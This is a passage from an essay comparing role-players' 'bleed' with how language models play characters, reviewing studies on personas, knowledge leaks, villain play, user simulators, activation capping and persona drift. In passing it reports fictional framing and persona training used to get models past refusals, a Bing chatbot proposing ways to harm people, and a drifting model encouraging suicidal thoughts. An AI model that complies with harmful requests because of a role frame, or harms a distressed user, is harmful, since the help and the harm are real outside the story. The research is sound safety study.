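The duchess's player decided what she wanted to change, but employees and pupils often don't get to decide. In *7 Samurai*, another of the four leadership larps, job candidates play peasants who pretend to be samurai to defend their village, while assessors watch and choose whom to hire. The designers wanted the story to give candidates an alibi, so they would relax and stop trying to look good. Personnel specialists who tried it at a conference in 2015 thought it worked.

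But the assessors judge candidates by how their characters behave, which an alibi is supposed to prevent. A candidate who realized this would probably become careful again, so the method works best on people who have forgotten that they agreed to be assessed.

Players can also learn the wrong lesson from *7 Samurai*. At the end they must negotiate with either the rebels or the emperor, and the designers consider the rebels the right choice because emperors don't bargain with peasants. A candidate might leave believing that negotiating with powerful people is useless, when she has only learned what the designers think about emperors. Hartyándi's *Groundhog* handles this better because two participants play the same difficult conversation between a manager and an adviser at least five times and see several outcomes. However, they still learn only how another participant thinks a manager would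 react.

Creane argues that educators are needed because immersion may make people better at a game without making them better at applying what they learned from it. An educator can ask which parts of the game resembled life and which the designer invented, but this helps only if the educator knows the answer.

The risk is greater when the subject is another group's life, because a short game can be vivid enough to feel like knowledge. Creane discusses Mattie Brice's *Eat* (2013), which Brice made for a partner who wanted to know more about her financial struggles. The game makes the player's own daily life harder, and Brice rejected requests to make it easier to play because being poor is inconvenient. She expected most people to refuse to play, and thought they should learn something from refusing. This is a good answer to people who want a game about poverty to be fun. But a player can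 stop whenever she likes and may come away thinking that poverty is mostly inconvenience, whereas Brice's partner could ask her what the game left out.

Another difficulty is that people who sign up for *Epiphany* or *MoveOn* already want to change, and might have done so by reading a good book instead. Designers can reply that nobody objects to a Spanish course on the grounds that its students already want to learn Spanish. That is a fair defence of running such larps, but it doesn't support the claim that they would change people whose employers sent them.

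Designers can also spread values that players never asked about. Players came to New World Magischola to play wizards. Bowman, who helped develop its consent rules, says that such tools led the surrounding community to value consent and inclusion more, an effect she calls memetic bleed. Most people would welcome that result, but a designer could use the same method to teach obedience.

The usual reply is to let people choose whether and how they take part. Participants in *MoveOn* set their own goals and get two chances to ask for changes to their characters. Bowman and colleagues advise against pushing people into subjects they aren't ready for, but concede that people sometimes discover their limits only after they have been harmed. Hatton and House would let trusted adults encourage a pupil to join a game as long as the pupil can still decline.

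That freedom can be hard to preserve in an institution. Jensen imagines a shy cadet who thinks role-play is silly but does his best because a supervisor is watching, so he looks just like a volunteer. Even a real volunteer may get more than she agreed to. Creane warns that a player who embraces change could end up in an identity crisis that the designer didn't foresee. A teacher can at least say beforehand what she hopes the game will teach, although pupils who know the intended lesson may simply repeat it in the debrief.

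## Does a language model's default character show through the parts it plays?

Software can now play characters too, and its training affects how it plays them. A *language model* is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and it writes by adding one predicted piece after another. Companies train most of these models further, using example answers and ratings of replies, so that they respond as a helpful assistant would. As a result, a trained chat model with no other part to play is fairly consistently polite, cooperative and careful. This is its *default assistant identity*, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) traces in the model's internal activity.

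People assign a different part through the *prompt*, the text a model receives before it replies. A prompt might begin "You are Marta, an innkeeper who cheats her guests" and go on to describe her past and the scene. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Oscars of AI Theater*, a survey of such role-playing, that playing a part can conflict with the model's training as an assistant. If a user asks a model to play the user's enemy, the more helpful the model is, the worse it plays the part.

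The closest counterpart of bleed-in would be a default disposition, or information the model has, that shapes what the character does in ways the part gives no reason for. This definition concerns only what the model writes and doesn't imply that the model has moods or that anyone behind the character feels anything.

Suppose Marta, who is meant to be a cheat, gives a guest the right change. The assistant's honesty may have shaped what she did, which would be the counterpart of bleed-in. The model may instead have portrayed her poorly and dropped the fact that she cheats. Or it may have a trained limit against writing out a fraud in any role. Limits and dispositions both come from training, so the line between them isn't sharp. But a limit affects only certain kinds of content, whereas a helpful disposition would also lead Marta to top up the guests' beer and warn them about the loose stair.

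### Taking the persona away

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what the part contributes from what the model contributes. They took 20 recent English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, checked that none of the tested models showed knowledge of them, and cut each one off somewhat past the middle. A model used the text up to that point to write a persona for each main character, covering traits, speech, relationships, secrets and goals. One of six models then played all the main characters: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 or Qwen3.7-Plus. Another model, acting much like a game master, set scenes, played minor characters and decided the result of each action, without a plot to follow.

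In one story, two restorers called Caspar and Nell want to collect their pay and leave a manor, but its owner, Lady Isolde, orders them into separate rooms. GPT-5.5, playing Caspar, had him refuse. The researchers then replaced his persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and repeated the choice, keeping his name, location, memories and the scene so far. Without the persona, Caspar walked towards the room as ordered while looking for exits.

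A judge model rated both actions on a five-step scale: yield, hold (wait or avoid acting), press (pursue a goal by ordinary means), oppose, and cross a line, for example by threats or deception. Given Caspar's persona and the situation, but not what he did, it also chose "oppose" as the fitting action. In this case, then, the persona accounted for the difference between the two actions.

The main results cover 2,824 choices by characters who still answered in keeping with their personas when interviewed during the story. In about three-quarters of these choices, the model's action without the persona already fit it. With the persona in place, 80 to 86% of actions fit, depending on the model. But only 7% of Gemini's actions, and 16 to 18% of the other models', both fit the persona and differed in strength from what the model did without it.

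The three choices in four show that a model can score well for staying in character even when the character has little influence on its choices. They aren't evidence of bleed-in, just as a cheerful woman who plays a cheerful innkeeper isn't showing bleed every time the innkeeper smiles.

The remaining quarter of choices, where the model's default fell outside what the persona accepted, is more informative. Five of the models acted in line with the persona in 54 to 68% of these choices, and Gemini did so in 36%. Lady Isolde's persona, for example, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude played her, she affirmed this in every interview and got full marks for it. But at a choice where her persona called for force, she backed down, as Claude did with no persona. Poor memory for the part can't explain why she backed down. Across all characters, interview scores hardly predicted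 how often a persona changed what a character did.

Zhang and colleagues describe each choice as a product of two weights:

probability of an action ∝ (how strongly the persona favours it) × (how readily the model produces it)

Suppose Isolde's persona favours a threat over waiting by 4 to 1, while the model favours waiting by 9 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 4 for waiting. The persona raises the chance that she makes the threat from 10% to about 31%, so she still usually waits.

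### Were the models too cautious?

Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that the model's default pulls characters towards the middle of the scale, where they calmly pursue their goals, at least as much as towards caution. Zhang and colleagues themselves conclude that the model is the cautious one where it diverges from the persona. The default was weaker than the persona required at about one choice in six, but stronger at one in ten. Characters crossed a line 80% of the time when they should have, but gave way only 67% of the time when they should have. Only about 11% of choices called for yielding or holding, so the figures for those choices are less certain.

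Removing the persona also understates its effect. Caspar refused in round 13, so even without his persona the model could read twelve rounds of him acting in character. Under two assumptions, Zhang and colleagues show that the true share of choices the persona changed lies between the 7 to 18% above and the 80 to 86% of actions that fitted the persona. That range is too wide to show whether the persona or the model mattered more overall.

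The study compares each replay with the rest of the story as its author wrote it. Thirty-nine of the 40 authors resolved the central tension, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In 118 the story stalled, and 102 were still moving when they ran out of rounds or time. In one script a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. The author has her accept, and two years later the couple are engaged, but in the replays by all six models she neither accepted nor refused.

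This is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because an author isn't in the same position as a player. An author can let two years pass or have a letter arrive, which players would call director stance. The models had to decide as the characters, and their instructions allowed caution, hesitation and waiting and told them never to add drama for its own sake. Human players might also have stalled under the same instructions, but none were tested. When GPT-5.5 played all 40 stories without personas, the results were even less eventful and less resolved, so the personas did move the stories along somewhat.

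The judge's decisions are also open to doubt. Three of the researchers labelled 300 choices, and their majority agreed only moderately with the judge about which action fitted the persona. They agreed with each other only about as much, which suggests that a persona often doesn't settle what its character would do.

### Characters who know too much

A model can also give a character knowledge she shouldn't have. Xiao Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, describes a character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said, and the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse. (This Zhang was not involved in *ANIMASK*.)

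Each of the study's 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. The leak rate is the percentage of replies that name the scene's own hidden fact, minus the percentage that name the twin's, which could only be a guess. In the first experiment, the leak rate for eleven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) was 67 percentage points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72 when the character couldn't hear it. When asked separately, most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived. In one reply, the character named the envelope the speakers were discussing, complained "I can't understand a word they're saying," and then named the parking lot too.

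A second experiment extended this to hidden actions, where the effect was 61 points, and private messages, where it was 72. The secrets also affected what characters did. When four of the models had characters choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact shifted the choice by 49 to 63 points.

Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked, with rates at or below 9 points. They also repeated almost everything the character was allowed to know, so their low rates didn't come from withholding information in general. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose rate for foreign speech was 26 points but fell to 3 when it did more reasoning before replying.

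Small changes to the prompt could undo good behaviour. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene's data changed, and Qwen3.8-27B went from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. Several such changes together raised two of the proprietary models from about zero to 13 and 21.

These leaks resemble metagaming, as when Anna's knight reached for a spear because Anna knew about the crossbow. But Anna would at least invent a reason for the spear. She would never have the knight announce that there is a crossbow, which would just be bad play.

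The two main kinds of leak also differ in where the knowledge comes from. The model knows Spanish whatever part it plays, so when a character who doesn't speak it translates for her friends, one of the model's standing abilities shows through. This resembles bleed-in. A secret told in English out of the character's earshot is only in the prompt for that scene, so when she reveals it, the leak is more like metagaming.

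Neither leak has much to do with the assistant's character. Models leaked only about 6 points less when they wrote the line as the scene's author than when they played the part. Xiao Zhang suggests that the models continue scenes as fiction often does, translating foreign speech for the reader and reporting what the characters missed. The sensitivity to layout also looks more like an unreliable skill than a settled disposition. A restriction learned in training is an unlikely explanation, since nothing in the scenes is forbidden.

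The most reliable remedy is to give the model only what its character perceives, much as some tabletop players leave the room while the game master talks to someone else. For example, the model is told "Alex appears to put something away" instead of what Alex hid and where. This lowered the average leak rate in the second experiment from 61 points to zero, and characters still reported what they were entitled to know. Asking models to first list what the character could perceive reduced leaks by about 65% in the first experiment, but some models put the secret on the list.

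### Villains and struggling students

If a model's default character is kind and honest, villains should be the hardest parts for it to play. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, while a judge model deducted points for anything out of character. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The biggest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not malicious.

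Yi and colleagues attribute models' weakness at playing villains to safety training. They note that models did worst with traits such as deceit and selfishness, and that Claude models, known for strict safety training, ranked much lower as villains than in general conversation. But they didn't compare any model with and without safety training. Qwen3-max and DeepSeek-V3 played villains worse than any of the Claude models did. Among the ten most common traits, loyalty, which safety training doesn't discourage, lost more points than cruelty or manipulativeness.

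Some failures were aggressive rather than gentle. Claude Opus 4.1 had two scheming rulers shout insults and shove when they should have been probing each other's weaknesses. An assistant's politeness doesn't explain that. The researchers think safety training may discourage deception more than aggression, but the model may simply have been poor at writing subtle manipulation.

The user is a more revealing part for a model to play. Developers often have one model play a human user in order to test another, and most users are neither wicked nor hard to understand. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that assistant models play users as too cooperative and orderly. In an example from *MIMESIS* (2026), an assistant wrongly told someone learning English that it had corrected missing commas. The real learner accepted this and kept chatting, but three leading models playing the learner took issue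 with the mistake.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared real students in maths tutoring with students played by a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The table gives the percentage of messages that showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Real students | Played by the model | Played by the model, pushed towards the user role |
|---|---|---|---|
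| Asks a clarifying question | 37.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 |
| Misunderstands | 21.5 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| Expresses doubt | 33.7 | 39.4 | 57.2 |
| Makes a mistake | 9.7 | 12.7 | 24.7 |

The students played by the model asked twice as many questions as real students and hardly ever misunderstood anything, as one might expect from a diligent assistant pretending to struggle. They made slightly more mistakes than real students, so they weren't simply too clever. For the last column, the researchers had the model reflect on the same conversations once as the user and once as the assistant, and took the average difference in its internal activity. They then shifted that activity in the user's direction while the model played the students. These students misunderstood nearly as often as real ones but expressed far too much doubt. Their writing style became a little more like that of real students, but their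 overall way of interacting did not.

This is probably the best evidence for a counterpart of bleed-in. The errors mostly make the character more like the assistant, and content restrictions are unlikely to explain them when the part is a confused maths student. Pushing the same model towards the user role also changed its behaviour without any new training, so it was already able to produce the missing confusion. Lack of skill still explains part of the gap, since the push overshot. The work is also mostly on one small model. *Flipping the Dialogue* found that a model trained to write as users do stays in the part better, but such training could work either by weakening the assistant's habits or by teaching the model how users write.

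### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would change only the default. Researchers could train two copies of a model with different harmless defaults, one blunt and brief, the other warm and talkative, and have both play the same forty innkeepers. If the blunt copy's innkeepers were consistently blunter, the default would be showing through. If both copies made the same mistakes, poor portrayal or a limit they share would be a more likely explanation.

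To look for a trained limit, researchers could compare a model with a copy trained the same way but without the safety training. They would need villains and harmless characters who are equally hard to play, such as a poisoner who lies to her guests and a hostess who lies to keep a birthday party secret. If the copy played only the poisoner better, a trained limit was probably responsible. If it played both better, the original may have a more general disposition towards honesty.

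Timid characters would help test the claim that a model's default caution shows through the parts it plays. A cautious default should make a reckless knight too careful but have little effect on a nervous clerk. If the clerk comes out too bold as often as the knight comes out too careful, the model is probably just playing everyone as moderately sensible.

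## Does a role-play frame protect a model's default assistant identity?

When a model's default identity shows through the character it is playing, this resembles bleed-in. The counterpart of bleed-out would be a character's trait that still shapes the model's writing after the role-play has ended, when nothing in the new request explains it. Suppose a user spends an hour talking to Marta, the cheating innkeeper, then asks the same model to help split a restaurant bill among friends. If the model quietly overcharges one of them, Marta's dishonesty may have carried over.

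After a role-play ends, its effect on the model's default assistant identity depends on whether the user continues the same conversation or starts a new one, and on whether the developers have trained the model on role-play.

### New conversations and training

A new conversation is the simplest case. A prompt doesn't change a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds to any text. Marta's lines can influence the next reply because the model receives the conversation so far each time it writes. A new conversation doesn't contain those lines, so they have no effect on it. The exception is a product with a memory, which saves notes about earlier conversations and adds them to the prompt.

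*ANIMASK* points out that training changes a model's weights, so editing the conversation cannot undo it. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), the average safety score of 95 models fell from 98 to 75 after fine-tuning (further training) on particular roles. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of them about helpful people who give subtly harmful advice once insulted. The model's default assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones.

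### How far a model is from its default

Within a single conversation, it helps to measure the default identity without relying on what the model writes about itself. Christina Lu and four colleagues developed such a measure in *The Assistant Axis* for three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They used five prompts for each role and the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. They discarded answers that didn't take on the role and averaged the activations for the rest. They also averaged the activations for answers the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference between the two:

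axis = average for the default assistant − average across the roles

A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default as it writes. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction in which the roles differed most, without singling out the assistant, and it was similar to this axis. Bards and ghosts were towards one end, and reviewers and consultants were towards the other, near the default.

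They could also push a model along the axis by adding to its activations. Without a push, Qwen still gave its name as Qwen when told to be a debugger. After a push away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. After a harder push, it described itself as C-17, a coder who prays to "the god of the code".

A model can leave its default assistant identity without being assigned a role. Lu and colleagues had other AI models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their default when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted from it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. Individual requests to write in a particular voice also moved the models away from their default, while technical questions and practical how-to questions kept them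 near it.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position on the axis. If so, there would be little bleed-out. However, people's messages usually follow from the earlier conversation, so the two influences are hard to separate.

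To keep models near their default, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the activations put the model at 3, the method adds 2 in the direction of the assistant. It changes nothing if the model is already at 7. With the minimum set at about the assistant's usual position, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to elicit them, and did no worse on tests of following instructions, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. None of these tests measured acting, and a model held this close to the assistant might play Marta as too honest.

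None of the three models was among the most capable available, and the users were simulated. A single direction is also unlikely to capture everything about a model's default assistant identity.

### Parts that fade before they end

In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen away from its default assistant identity, and ordinary requests for explanations moved it back. Qwen consistently went along with earlier requests for illegal help, but eventually refused one in half of the reruns, even though nobody had ended the role-play.

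Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found the same tendency on a larger scale. They gave seven models parts such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. They cut the conversations off at different points and asked the same test questions each time. The characters faded over time, and faded more when the user wanted recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed the character. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved from the character's towards those they gave with no part. Models playing a part were at first more willing than usual to answer unsafe requests, but this difference also shrank.

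The prompt assigning the part remained in context throughout, and the conversations were well within the length the models could process. This is more like a player gradually dropping her character's accent than like bleed-out.

### An agent called Paul

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul lost the instructions that defined its role, but the conversation remained. Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and its user talked to it on Discord. Between messages, software sent it automatic "heartbeat" prompts to check whether anything needed doing. After several of these, the agent answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and claimed that it couldn't send messages on Discord.

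Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the software, which had supplied Paul's description only on the first turn. On later turns the model received the conversation so far, but not the description. He then varied what the model received:

| Paul's description | What came before the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | No failures in 20 sessions |
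| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | Failures in 37 of 40 sessions |
| On the first turn only | A conversation between Paul and a person | Paul never treated as someone else in 20 sessions |
| Restored for the test message | Heartbeats without the description | Paul back in 10 of 10 sessions |

The model failed if it treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that the user was writing to it, or included the code for answering a heartbeat. A single heartbeat caused failures in all ten sessions that had only one.

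In the original incident, the agent seemed to recover after the user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate". The same reply restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro also asked recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description. He settled on this way of sorting the answers after coders disagreed about an earlier one, which gave a similar result. A user could therefore have an ordinary conversation without noticing that the default identity had returned.

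The 20 sessions in which the model kept playing Paul after his description was removed look more like bleed-out. But nobody had told the model that the part was over, and the text it had to continue was a conversation with Paul, so it was to be expected that it would go on as him.

The experiments tested only one model. The instructions that remained came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and may have prompted the model to call itself Claude. The heartbeats were automatic and also differed in content from the conversation with a person, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

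### What a part leaves behind

In *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one personality, let it talk for several turns, and then told it to adopt a second. They report that the first personality continued to affect the model's behaviour. But they added the second instruction without removing the first, so the model may have been following both.

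Models also tend to repeat what they have just done, whether or not they are playing a character. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured this tendency for refusals, flattery and made-up facts. For refusals, for example, it added the probability that a model refuses after refusing to the probability that it complies after complying. If the previous reply made no difference, a model that refuses 30% of the time would have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so the sum would be 1. The average sum was 1.31, and it was highest for refusals.

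So if Marta has been cheating guests for an hour and the model then cheats someone over a restaurant bill, this general tendency could be the cause. To attribute the model's cheating to the role, researchers would need to compare this conversation with one that contained as much cheating but no character.

There is better evidence that prompting a model to play a role leaves its grasp of facts mostly unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, including Darwin. They used a *truth probe*, a classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations, to test claims that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an ether. The model always answered questions about its identity in character, yet the probe scored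 these false beliefs as only slightly less false than comparable claims that the figure would have rejected.

The models were also challenged after each was fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers. When told that many experts disagreed, the Llama versions defended the old errors only 14% of the time, and often retracted them while staying in character. A more thorough method of character training raised the rate of defending the errors to 62%.

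The prompting result resembles the cognitive quarantine that Nichols and Stich proposed for people who pretend. It doesn't prove that the model has one, because the probe may detect how plausible a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true. The tests also took place while the model was playing the role, when a quarantine would apply, so they can't rule out effects that last after the role-play ends.

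### What a model's alibi covers

In role-playing games, an alibi keeps a character's acts from counting as evidence of what the player is like. A role-play frame can do the same for a model's words. If a model playing Marta boasts of watering the beer, the boast is poor evidence that the default assistant would deceive a customer, though it is good evidence that the model can write a dishonest character.

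But the frame doesn't protect anyone who acts on the words. Suppose a user, half in play, asks Marta whether the mushrooms in the user's own fridge are safe to eat, and Marta says yes. If the mushrooms are poisonous, they will harm the user even though a fictional innkeeper gave the answer. Fictional framing can also lead models to help with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and the help works just as well outside the story.

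The frame matters even less when a model can operate tools, such as an email account. If a model playing a ruthless manager uses a real account to send an employee a dismissal email, a real person receives it.

Users can also experience bleed. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) applies the term to the journalist Kevin Roose, who was deeply unsettled by a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He had given it the familiar story of an AI that becomes too powerful, and it responded by proposing ways to harm people. The paper leaves open whether Roose saw the conversation as role-play. If he didn't, he lacked even the protection that players get from knowing they have agreed to a game.

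### Leaving a part

In larps, players check on each other with a gesture no character would make. A user can ask a model a question out of character, but the model may answer as the character. The agents that chatted normally after losing Paul show that ordinary behaviour isn't a reliable answer either. Agreeing at the start on a phrase that always ends the role-play would be clearer.

Often the user needs checking on, and the model has to notice. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Llama drifted from its default assistant identity while talking to a simulated user in distress, and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. With activation capping, it recognised the distress. Llama hadn't been given a character to play, but a model absorbed in playing someone's devoted companion might miss the same signs.

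Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same in every part. It also forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. A sincere question therefore works somewhat like a check-in, but the model has to recognise that it is sincere. If a user asks Marta, "Are you even real?", the user may be getting worried or may be playing a guest who is teasing the innkeeper.

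A model can leave a part more completely than any player can, because a new conversation without memory removes everything the character did. De-roling within the same conversation is less certain to work. A model can write "I was Marta, and now I am the assistant", but Marta's lines are still in the text it receives for the next reply. With Paul, restoring the description worked every time, while contradicting the agent usually failed. Those attempts were meant to return the agent to a part, not to end one, but they suggest that changing the instructions will work better than having the model say it has left the role.

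### A proposed test

No model in these experiments was asked the same questions before playing a role, after playing it, and again after the role-play was explicitly ended. The test proposed below would do this.

Give Marta a trait that has little to do with innkeeping, such as a distrust of banks. Then write questions that this trait might affect, such as where to keep £500 for a holiday. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between what a model states and what it does, so the test should include some choices made with tools, such as moving pretend money between accounts. Ask the questions at four points:

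1. before the part begins;
2. after thirty turns as Marta, when the user simply changes the subject;
3. after the user has also said that the game is over and asked the assistant to answer as itself;
4. in a new conversation without memory.

Researchers can ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. They can't do this with a player, who remembers having answered the questions before.

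In a comparison conversation, the model would discuss inns and distrust of banks for thirty turns without playing a character. Suppose it recommends cash in 10% of answers before role-playing, 40% after playing Marta and 16% after the comparison conversation. Playing the character would then account for 24 of the 40 percentage points. If the figure fell to 17% after the explicit ending, the ending would have removed nearly all of that effect. The figure should return to about 10% in the new conversation. If it doesn't, the researchers should check whether they left a memory feature on.

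They should run the third step both with and without Marta's original prompt, since a model still instructed to be Marta has not really stopped playing her. They should also try an innkeeper who trusts banks completely. If both innkeepers made the model recommend cash more often, the cause would probably not be the innkeepers' opinions.

### Where the comparison with players fails

Bleed can show between games, while the player is doing unrelated things. The woman whose character, an innkeeper, lost a son was sad on the bus and again at breakfast. But if nobody sends a model another message, it produces no more text in which bleed could show, and a new conversation starts from the same weights.

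Models also have no fellow players who share the contract. Ben and Anna can agree on what kind of game they want, complain when someone breaks the agreement, and make up afterwards. A model's frame is mainly a set of instructions that a company or a user may have written alone. The other person may not know that the model is playing a part, as when a customer writes to "Paul" and assumes he is a man in an office.

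A model's statements about itself may be further role-play. Most of the evidence about bleed comes from players' reports. These can be mistaken, but a player who says she is still sad usually is. If a model writes that it still feels a little like Marta, it may only be producing what people tend to say after playing a part. Fraile Navarro similarly treats his own question as a measure of behaviour, not as evidence of experience. The proposed test therefore relies on the model's advice and choices rather than its reports of how it feels.

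The default is also a kind of character, and it seems to be built from characters the models had already learned. When Lu and colleagues pushed models without any assistant training towards the assistant end of the axis, the models increasingly described themselves as having jobs like therapist or consultant. *Story Imprinting* also trained a model on stories in which helpful people mention bees when told not to do something, and dismissive people mention crows. The default assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit of mentioning bees, although all the characters were human. So when Marta's part ends, the model goes back to the part its developers trained it to play, whereas a human player would stop acting.
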